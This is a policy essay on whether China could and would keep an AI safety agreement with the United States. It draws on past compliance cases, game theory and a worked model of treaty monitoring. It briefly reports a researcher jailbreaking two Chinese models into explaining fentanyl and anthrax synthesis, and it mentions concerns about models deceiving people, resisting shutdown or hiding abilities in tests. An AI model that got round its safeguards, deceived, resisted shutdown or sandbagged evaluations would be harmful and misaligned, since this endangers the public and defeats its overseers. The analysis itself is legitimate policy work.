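Weak capacity is a poorer excuse in the later case of HFC-23, a waste gas with a powerful warming effect. China agreed in 2021 to destroy it "to the extent practicable". According to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, the world released 14,000 tonnes of it in 2023, five times what governments had reported, and 40% came from eastern China. About two dozen Chinese factories probably produce most of the country's share. Beijing knows where they are, and many already have incinerators that can destroy nearly all the gas at modest cost. Draft rules from January 2024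 would have required factories to destroy the gas, but they were still not in force in May 2025. A Chinese scientist who helped draft them said the companies were complaining. Emissions from eastern China did fall by 30% between 2019 and 2023. The promise was vague enough that China may not have broken it, but the government could clearly have done more.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

In early 2003 Chinese officials hid the extent of SARS, a deadly new lung disease, for months. Two years later the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted stricter International Health Regulations, which bind China. A government must assess reports of an urgent health event within 48 hours. If the event might become an international emergency, it then has 24 hours to notify the WHO. Notification is required if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could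 spread abroad, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade. A government must also respond within 24 hours when the WHO asks about an outbreak, and must keep sharing what it learns.

After SARS, China built a computer system through which hospitals could report unexplained pneumonia straight to Beijing. It didn't work as intended in Wuhan in December 2019. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who preferred to control what went into the system. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals an internal warning, which leaked. The commission announced 27 cases the next day. The WHO learned of the outbreak by monitoring the internet and asked China about it on 1 January. China answered two days later.

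Local officials then made matters worse. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. Wuhan announced no new infections for much of the first half of January, when the city and its province were holding their annual political meetings.

The national authorities also held information back. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Several laboratories had worked out its genetic sequence by then, but it was not made public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without approval. The Associated Press later reported that on 14 January the head of the commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The government did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan's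 mayor said on state television that he had needed authorisation to disclose more. This defence was convenient for him, but local officials in China do generally need such authorisation.

In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the outbreak for the WHO, praised Wuhan's doctors for spotting the disease quickly. But it found that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January, that the WHO could have declared an emergency about a week earlier, and that many other governments then wasted February. A second review, of the regulations, found that many countries had neglected their duties and that the WHO had no means of enforcing them. Neither body ruled on whether China had broken the law, though it probably had, given the late reply and the withheld sequence. In June 2025 the WHO's advisers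 on the origin of the virus said China had still not provided genetic data from early patients that they had requested.

This is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026. Reporting an outbreak did not require China to give up any military or industrial capability, but it was embarrassing, and officials at each level had reasons to wait. Reports of an accident at an AI company could be delayed in the same way. A city government might keep the news from Beijing, and Beijing might then keep it from Washington while it worked out what had happened. Both delays would matter most in the first days, when a warning is most useful.

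### What Beijing can make AI developers do

Beijing has much more control over AI developers than it had over foam makers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must register a chatbot or similar public service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. The company must also pass a security assessment before releasing the service. The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

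These reviews mainly concern what a model says. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw samples from it. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with threats to the political system and continuing with discrimination, business secrets and personal rights. Loss of control over a model and help with biological weapons are not on the list, although the introduction recommends that developers pay attention to them.

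The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a very powerful model for its own use without going through this review. A pause in frontier development would have to cover that kind of training, so Beijing would need new rules.

Beijing has other ways to put pressure on companies. Online businesses need licences. State-linked funds own 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. Large companies have Communist Party committees. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores within days of its listing in New York. If Xi ordered a leading AI company to halt a training run, it would almost certainly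 obey.

Leaders can't give such an order about everything, and they attend first to politics and growth. In late 2025 Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, got DeepSeek's R1 model and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax. He used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT about three years earlier, before OpenAI blocked it. The government closely supervises both Chinese companies. His test was informal and newer models may do better, but it suggests that regulators had not made this danger a priority.

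### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares them with the commitments that 16 companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Both groups promised to test for severe dangers, to be open about what their models can do, and to make staff responsible for safety. The Chinese text says more about data security and open-source models but puts much less weight on limits to risk. The Seoul companies promised to define the risks they would not accept and to say what they would do if a model came close to posing them.

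The commitments are voluntary, but the industry alliance behind them works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier pledges foreshadowed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The new commitments could therefore become law more easily than similar ones in the United States.

Chinese organisations restated the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reported that DeepSeek was missing from this second round and found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A reader commented under the article that the second document was only a work plan, which nobody had yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first one. If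 so, DeepSeek's absence means little, but companies' disclosures about themselves are still weak evidence that they have fulfilled their commitments.

The most substantial work came from Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed. In July 2025, the lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed method for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues considered this a significant step but still judged Chinese safety work far less mature than American work.

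Western companies have a patchy record too. The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by then and published its finished version that August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which it published weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise. Chinese companies did worse on the Seoul commitments, but very few of them had signed. No company anywhere faced a penalty for falling short, so the comparison is better evidence about voluntary promises than about China.

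### Distillation and smuggled chips

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In an earlier case, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

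Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one reason among several.

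The accusation is against companies, and the public evidence does not show that Beijing directed them. China had not promised to prevent distillation, so the practice breaks none of its international commitments. But in their answer, the officials defended the technique and did not offer to restrain the companies. If an AI agreement banned unauthorised distillation, Beijing would have to stop a practice it now regards as normal and useful.

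Chip smuggling raises a similar question. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Most of this trade probably involves private dealers and front companies, but some of the customers are state institutions. Reuters found in 2024 that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought servers containing restricted chips through public tenders.

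Smuggling chips into China breaks American export law, which China has never accepted and has no duty to enforce. But its customs officers can act when Beijing wants them to. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to check shipments for Nvidia chips, because the government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips instead. The crackdown eventually covered smuggled chips too. The checks probably missed some chips, but they make it harder for Beijing to argue that it cannot police the trade. An agreement that required China to report its stock of chips would run into a different problem, because companies would have to admit to owning illegally obtained chips.

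### Provinces, regulators and the nuclear example

Some critics of ambitious AI treaties argue that China could not carry one out even if its leaders were sincere. Local officials advance by bringing growth and investment to their area, and a successful AI company or a large data centre brings both. These officials might warn a local company about inspections, delay the inspections or help the company under-report its computing power. The China Media Project points out that provinces have often put growth before safety rules, and that Beijing itself wants AI in use across 70% of society and the economy within two years.

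Local cheating slowed China's clean-up of its air, but a determined central government overcame much of it. After China began a national campaign against smog in 2013, some local governments protected their factories and falsified pollution figures. In the northern city of Linfen, officials had people tamper with six monitoring stations about 100 times in a year. A court jailed the head of the environment bureau and others in 2018. Beijing took over the monitoring stations and sent out inspection teams that bypassed local governments. Average levels of fine particles across the country fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020.

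The critics also argue that many treaty proposals assume a national agency that can shut down a project even when the government wants it to continue. China has no such agency. Its AI regulators answer to the same Party leadership that wants AI to succeed. They can be very powerful against a company, but they cannot overrule the leaders, and they tend to enforce rules in campaigns when the leaders demand it.

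Civil nuclear power is the best counterexample to these arguments. China has nearly 60 reactors and has had no known serious accident. Its nuclear safety regulator isn't independent either, but it has technical expertise and invites foreign experts to review its work. International inspectors can check the nuclear material at civilian sites that China has opened to them. The central government can also halt the industry's expansion. It stopped approving new reactors five days after the Fukushima disaster began in March 2011 and did not resume until October 2012.

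The nuclear regulator belongs to the same environment ministry that overlooked the CFC-11 plants. The main difference is that a few state-owned companies run all the reactors, which are large and fixed in place, whereas the foam industry has thousands of small firms. The largest AI training runs are currently more like reactors, because they need vast data centres that only a handful of companies can afford. Beijing could probably enforce a limit on these training runs within China. It would have much more difficulty controlling smuggled chips in small data centres, or what thousands of companies do with models they have already downloaded.

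The nuclear example has limits. A reactor accident would harm China first, so its leaders want the safety rules to work, while a secret AI project could give China an advantage. China also has not been fully open about nuclear problems. News of damaged fuel at the Taishan plant in southern China became public in June 2021 because CNN obtained a letter in which a French partner asked the US government for help. China then confirmed the damage, said it was minor, and shut the reactor down some weeks later.

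The internet regulator and industry ministry have no authority over the People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi. If the army trained a banned model, the top leadership would almost certainly have approved the project, and Beijing could not plausibly blame a company or a province. Officers may hide things from their commanders, as the corruption cases against senior generals since 2023 suggest. But foreign governments would have little chance of telling whether the leadership had approved a project, because China would be least willing to let inspectors into military sites.

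## China's reasons to keep or break an AI agreement

China's leaders could probably stop the largest training runs in the country if they wanted to. Whether they would want that depends on how they rank four outcomes: both countries stop, both carry on, only China stops, or only the United States stops.

### Why the ranking matters

If a pause in training stronger models is a prisoner's dilemma, each government most prefers to continue while its rival stops, followed by a joint pause, then a race, and lastly stopping alone. Each government is then better off continuing whatever its rival does, because it wins if the rival has stopped and avoids defeat if the rival has not.

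An assurance game differs from a prisoner's dilemma only in that each government prefers a joint pause to winning alone, so it gains nothing by cheating if its rival complies. The agreement can still fail, because stopping alone remains the worst outcome and a government that doubts its rival may carry on to be safe.

Another possibility is that a government prefers an open race to a joint pause, a situation game theorists call deadlock. Such a government has no reason to sign in good faith, though it might sign to slow its rival down.

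| Outcome for a government | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries on, its rival stops | Best | Second | Best |
| Both stop | Second | Best | Third |
| Both carry on | Third | Third | Second |
| It stops, its rival carries on | Worst | Worst | Worst |

Which game a government is in depends mostly on how likely its leaders think advanced AI is to cause a disaster that would also hurt the winner, for instance because its makers lost control of it, and on how much they think the winner would gain. If they expect that the first country to build much stronger AI will dominate the world for decades at little risk to itself, they face a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. If they think the winner would probably lose control of its own system, or that its rival would catch up within months, they are closer to an assurance game. Leaders could therefore become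 more willing to cooperate after a bad accident and less willing after a military breakthrough.

People in both countries express both beliefs. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The next day, Chinese experts took the opposite view in Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, arguing that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks disappear (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

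The game can also differ between obligations. Neither government gains if a terrorist uses a Chinese or American model to make a biological weapon, so rules to prevent this come close to an assurance game. A cap on computing power looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

### The case for expecting a violation

Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, makes the most forceful case that Beijing would not keep a serious agreement. McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

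McGuire accepts that dangerous models in the hands of terrorists threaten both China and the United States and will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks Beijing worries much more about falling further behind. He put China eight months behind the United States, a gap that he believes its leaders expect to close. Narrowing the gap would let China make more use of AI for hacking, espionage and war, and would help its companies win more of the world market. China would give up these gains if it kept an agreement that stopped it from catching up.

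McGuire thinks China could also cheat with little risk, because nobody could verify compliance and Beijing does not expect American reprisals. He points to chip smuggling and distillation as signs of how badly China wants to catch up, although Beijing may not have directed either. He also cites China's poor record on arms control. He says leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

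McGuire adds that China's leaders have had no lesson like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American and Soviet leaders learned to fear a catastrophe. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

McGuire expects China to act in bad faith as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment. If tighter export controls widened America's lead to 18 or 24 months, he expects that China would want limits on American AI and would be far more likely to keep an agreement.

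That last step is the weakest. A country two years behind would have more reason to want an agreement, but also more to gain from a secret project while its rival paused. McGuire answers that superior American AI would detect the cheating. In that case, China would comply because of the risk of detection, and a wide gap would help only to the extent that it improved detection.

### Checking the case against Chinese sources

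McGuire's main diplomatic evidence is the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the only formal AI dialogue the two governments held under Biden. He says Washington sent leading technical experts to discuss shared risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips.

The public record supports about half of this. A diplomat, Yang Tao, did lead the Chinese delegation, but according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), it also included people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and its two leaders were policy officials too.

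According to China's account of the meeting, translated by Geopolitechs, both sides presented their views of AI's risks and what they were doing about them, and China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, was certain this meant the export controls. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. McGuire may know from colleagues how much of the day was spent on complaints, which the published summaries don't include. The summaries do show that Beijing will bring chips into any conversation about AI safety.

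The claim about military strategists is harder to check, because McGuire does not name them. Chinese military writers do use the phrase "arms control struggle", but the Communist Party uses "struggle" for almost any contest of interests, including ordinary diplomacy. The word alone is therefore poor evidence that China would cheat.

Chinese diplomats have insisted that the two largest nuclear powers cut their arsenals first, and in a December 2021 paper on military AI they asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. Both positions fit McGuire's view that Beijing sees arms control as a way for the strong to stay ahead. They also suggest that Beijing objects mainly to unequal limits, which leaves more room for a deal than if it objected to all limits.

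McGuire's point about the missile crisis is less convincing, because China's leaders have had a nuclear scare of their own. In the autumn of 1969, after fighting on the Soviet border, they feared a Soviet nuclear attack and most of them left Beijing. The scare led to no arms control with Moscow, which is a reason to doubt that a frightening AI accident would lead to an agreement by itself.

McGuire also predicted that the only military use of AI both countries would give up would probably be in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Six months later Bessent described the broader understanding from Shenzhen, as AsiaOne reported. If Bessent's account is accurate, China has said it would do more than McGuire expected, though it may not follow through.

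### Official warnings and the Party's interest in control

Chinese officials have warned about AI for years. In its 2017 AI development plan, the government called for the technology to be safe, reliable and controllable. It also set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and officials have pursued both aims since.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of the later warnings. MIRI is an American research group that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, so it had strong reason to pick encouraging statements, but the speakers are senior. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious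 danger that everybody ignores. In July 2026 Xi himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi publicly called for limits on AI, saying that the United States and China had the ability and the responsibility to keep it under human control. Trump, by contrast, had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

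China also wants to build institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025*, 2025). The proposal is weak evidence that China would accept limits on itself. Castillo and Chan write that Xi has promoted a governance framework among developing countries while presenting China as a pioneer of open-source AI. An organisation built on those lines would increase China's influence while placing little burden on its developers.

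Some prominent Chinese scientists go further than the officials. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. MIRI lists both men among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025. But other scientists with official positions disagree. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

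*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents that governments and companies in the two countries wrote mainly for readers at home. It leaves out international declarations because statements made to foreigners may be meant only for them. The paper found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But much of the strongest agreement concerned ordinary problems, such as unreliable systems and users who cannot tell how a system works, and governments that agree on those could still refuse to cap computing power.

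More recent Chinese guidance covers the more serious risks. MIRI quotes a September 2026 framework from TC260, China's main body for AI and cybersecurity standards, which warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It also discusses models that resist being shut down or hide their abilities in tests. TC260's 2024 standard for chatbots did not include loss of control in its list of 31 risks, so official thinking has changed. However, the framework is only guidance, and companies don't have to follow it.

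The Party's interest in its own survival is probably a better reason than any speech to take these warnings seriously. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how the authorities deleted a law professor's posts about surveillance and barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta. A party this determined to keep control is unlikely to want an AI that nobody controls, so its leaders could want rules against building one even if they don't care about humanity in general.

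But Wang also writes that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by "AI safety". China could sincerely support a rule against uncontrollable systems and still refuse any inspection that might reveal how its police use AI. Few people inside China could hold the government to its word either. In the United States, companies, courts, journalists and campaign groups argue over AI policy in public, but Wang finds that their Chinese counterparts have no independent means of putting pressure on the state.

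### What would count as evidence

A statement is good evidence only if a government that planned to cheat would be unlikely to make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of governments that meant to keep an AI agreement would make speeches about human control, and that 80% of those that meant to cheat would do the same. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a government was sincere would raise that to only 53% after hearing such a speech. Suppose also that 50% of sincere governments would open their largest data centres to foreign inspectors, but only 10% of those that meant to cheat would. An observer who saw a government do this could raise the estimate from 50% to 83%.

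China's record shows the difference between a promise alone and one backed by action. In 2015 Xi stood next to Obama and promised that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets, but Chinese hackers kept stealing them. China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first has been more believable, because for decades China kept a small arsenal and is thought to have stored most warheads away from their missiles, which left it more exposed to a surprise attack. The arsenal's recent growth has weakened that evidence, although the wording of the promise hasn't changed.

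The most telling steps China could take on AI would be ones that harm its own interests. Beijing could pass a binding law on models that companies train only for their own use, which its 2023 rules exempt. It could punish a leading developer for ignoring a dangerous capability, not just for letting a chatbot give politically unacceptable answers. It could stop companies from publishing the weights of their most hazardous models, giving up some of the foreign influence that open models bring. Or it could report an embarrassing accident before foreigners found out. The speeches and frameworks above don't commit China to any of these steps.

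The same discount applies to hostile statements. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by complaining about "fearmongering". Beijing gave up nothing by saying this, and it might have been an opening position. Castillo and Chan note that China's minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

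### The follower's choice

By McGuire's figures, a pause would keep China in second place, eight months behind, while an open race could end with China level or 24 months behind. China's leaders will refuse a pause if they expect to draw level, but would find it attractive if they expect the gap to triple.

Evidence on how far China trails the United States in AI is mixed. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December China's best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best public American ones. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap is probably wider. On chips, McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese experts still sound confident. In Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no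 moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), they attribute the American debate over slowing AI development to anxiety about competition with China.

China faced a similar choice over nuclear test bans. In 1963 it denounced the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a fraud, because the treaty would have barred it from testing its first bomb. It tested that bomb the following year. It signed the complete test ban in September 1996, two months after finishing a final series of tests, when it apparently considered its arsenal good enough.

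Japan accepted a freeze while it was behind when it signed the naval treaty of 1922, which limited it to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, reasoned that Japan could not afford an unlimited race against a much richer country. But many naval officers found the ratio humiliating. They prevailed in the 1930s, and Japan left the treaty. A country that is behind may agree to stay behind as long as its leaders think a race would be worse, but new leaders may disagree.

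Beijing now seems to think it can catch up, so it would probably refuse to sign a pause. Its view could change if American companies began to widen their lead, for example because AI systems were speeding up the companies' research. China would then have more reason both to sign a pause and to cheat on it, so a sudden Chinese interest in one should not by itself reassure Washington.

### Why Beijing doubts Washington

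The September appeal for a slowdown gave Beijing strong reason to be suspicious. In the essay that began it, Amodei asked American developers to slow down. He also asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", but also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

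Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' own *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. These facts are not in dispute, though state media have an interest in making American motives look bad. An American reader would be just as suspicious of a Chinese company that called for restraint while it expanded.

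American policy on AI risk has also changed with the president. Biden's 2023 executive order set up safety testing and reporting for powerful models, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Siddiqui and colleagues had relied heavily on Biden's order as evidence of common ground with China, and had to add a note that it no longer applied.

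Trump's position changed during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably wonder which of these positions an agreement would be based on.

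Siddiqui and colleagues find more continuity in American policy than this suggests. Presidents of both parties have been willing to hold some talks with Beijing and have restricted its access to advanced chips. The chip controls began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's officials expanded them four times. This continuity does little to reassure Beijing, because the steadiest part of American AI policy is aimed at China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported the day after the Shenzhen meeting that new American chip curbs and shifting politics in Washington were already straining the truce.

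The American constitution also makes it hard for presidents to bind their successors. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which is very hard to get, so presidents often make international commitments on their own authority, and later presidents can drop these just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an AI agreement he signed in 2027 might have less than two years before a new president reconsidered it.

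The two governments therefore fear different things. Washington worries mostly that China will cheat in secret. Beijing has less reason to worry about secret cheating, because a large project would be hard to hide in the United States, but it has good reason to expect the United States to leave the agreement openly. The United States would then resume AI development in the lead and with more chips than China. A Chinese government that expected this would want to keep its engineers and data centres ready to restart at once. American intelligence agencies could easily mistake those preparations for a plan to cheat.

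## How much monitoring it takes to deter secret violations

Monitoring can deter secret violations even if it wouldn't catch all of them. A government considering a secret AI project will weigh what it could gain if nobody noticed in time against what it would lose if somebody did. The larger the gain is relative to the loss, the more likely detection has to be to deter the project.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much monitoring would deter secret violations of a three-year pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats the two as generic rivals, but they closely resemble the United States and China. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the most important of them. They help show how the parts of the problem fit together but can't be used to predict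 what Beijing would do.

### Four outcomes and their values

Each country either keeps the pause or secretly continues developing AI. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and a further 4 to strategic control, meaning dominance over the other country. A country that successfully breaks the pause while the other keeps it gets all of the control. If both pause or both continue, each can expect half. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one continues and 40% if both do.

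value of an outcome = chance of no catastrophe × value of surviving − cost

| Outcome for a country | Chance of no catastrophe | Value of surviving | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected breakout (T) | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Open race (R) | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, these values produce a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race.

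Monitoring lowers the expected value of cheating. If one country cheats, pieces of evidence ("findings") turn up at random, at an average rate of m per month. If a finding arrives within the response window of w months, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheating country ends up in an open race worth 1.0. Otherwise, the cheating country gets the full 3.2.

### The deterrence condition

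When findings arrive at random at rate m, the chance that none arrives in w months is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. The chance of catching a cheat in time is therefore 1 − e^(−mw), and on average cheating is worth

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Compliance pays if C is at least as large as this. Subtracting R from both sides leaves

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Dividing by T − R, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the amount of monitoring that deters:

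m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

The condition does not include the price of monitoring, because both countries pay it in advance whether or not they later cheat.

With Gan's values, T − R is 2.2 and C − R is 1.5, so the logarithm is 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so deterrence requires about 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, a violation would go unnoticed for 31 months on average, and the chance of catching it within 12 months is only 32%.

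A chance of about 32% that the rival finds out in time is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats has more to lose than to gain. If it succeeds, its payoff is 3.2 instead of the 2.5 it would get by complying, a gain of 0.7. If its rival finds out in time, its payoff is 1.0, a loss of 1.5. A 68% chance of gaining 0.7 roughly balances a 32% chance of losing 1.5.

Some real violations have taken longer to discover than even this modest rate implies. Chinese factories made banned CFC-11 for about five years before scientists reported it. If five years were the average, the detection rate would be 0.017 per month, about half the rate needed for deterrence in Gan's example. But nobody had been looking for CFC-11 production, and systems built to detect violations have done much better. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, found that the strongest nuclear monitoring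 systems had no known major failures and had caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems had missed some.

### The most that both sides will pay

Governments could simply monitor more, but monitoring costs money and they may refuse to pay for it. Gan sets the price at 27 for each unit of m. At the deterrent level of 0.032, each country pays about 0.86, which cuts the value of the pause from 2.5 to 1.64. That still beats a race, so both would sign. They would stop signing once monitoring used up everything they gain by avoiding a race:

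highest acceptable m = (C − R) ÷ unit cost = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056

An agreement can therefore work at the start if it provides for 0.032 to 0.056 findings per month. A country would gain by cheating if there were less monitoring, and at least one country would rather race if there were more. If the unit cost rose above 47, no level of monitoring would prevent both problems.

The figure of 27 is invented, like the others, and the real one will depend on the monitoring tools. The idea of a ceiling is still useful, because people who doubt China's good faith tend to ask for more inspection, and past some point the extra inspection makes the agreement worth less than no agreement.

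### Deterring a violation and preventing one

At the deterrence threshold, a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. A government that calculates as Gan assumes would not attempt one, because on average it would do no better than by complying. But a government might attempt one anyway if its leader enjoys risk or underestimates the monitoring, or if its army starts a project that nobody has properly assessed.

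An American planner would want both probabilities:

chance of a successful breakout = chance of an attempt × chance that no finding arrives in time

If there were a 10% chance that China would attempt a breakout despite the deterrent, the chance of a successful breakout would be 10% × 68%, or about 7%. Whether 7% is tolerable depends on how bad a Chinese breakout would be.

Preventing a breakout takes far more monitoring than deterring one. Holding a cheat's chance of success to 10% requires e^(−12m) = 0.1, so m must be ln(10) ÷ 12, or about 0.19 findings per month. That is six times the deterrent level and more than three times the ceiling. Monitoring at the ceiling would let 51% of breakouts succeed. The unit cost would have to fall from 27 to below 8 before both countries would pay for a 90% chance of timely detection.

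This gap may explain part of the disagreement over whether an AI pause is verifiable. Two people can agree that a monitoring system would miss two violations in three, yet one can accept it because they trust deterrence while the other finds it useless because they think a single successful breakout would be a disaster.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, developers can keep installing chips during a pause. Compute doubles every six months, but because extra compute has diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret project that starts two years into the pause has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, and reaches the frozen frontier much sooner. Each country therefore has less time to respond to a secret project by the other, even though both countries' declared models have not changed since the pause began.

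The window starts at 12 months even though the follower is only six months behind. Gan attributes 81% of the follower's initial progress to diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Will both still pay? |
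|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

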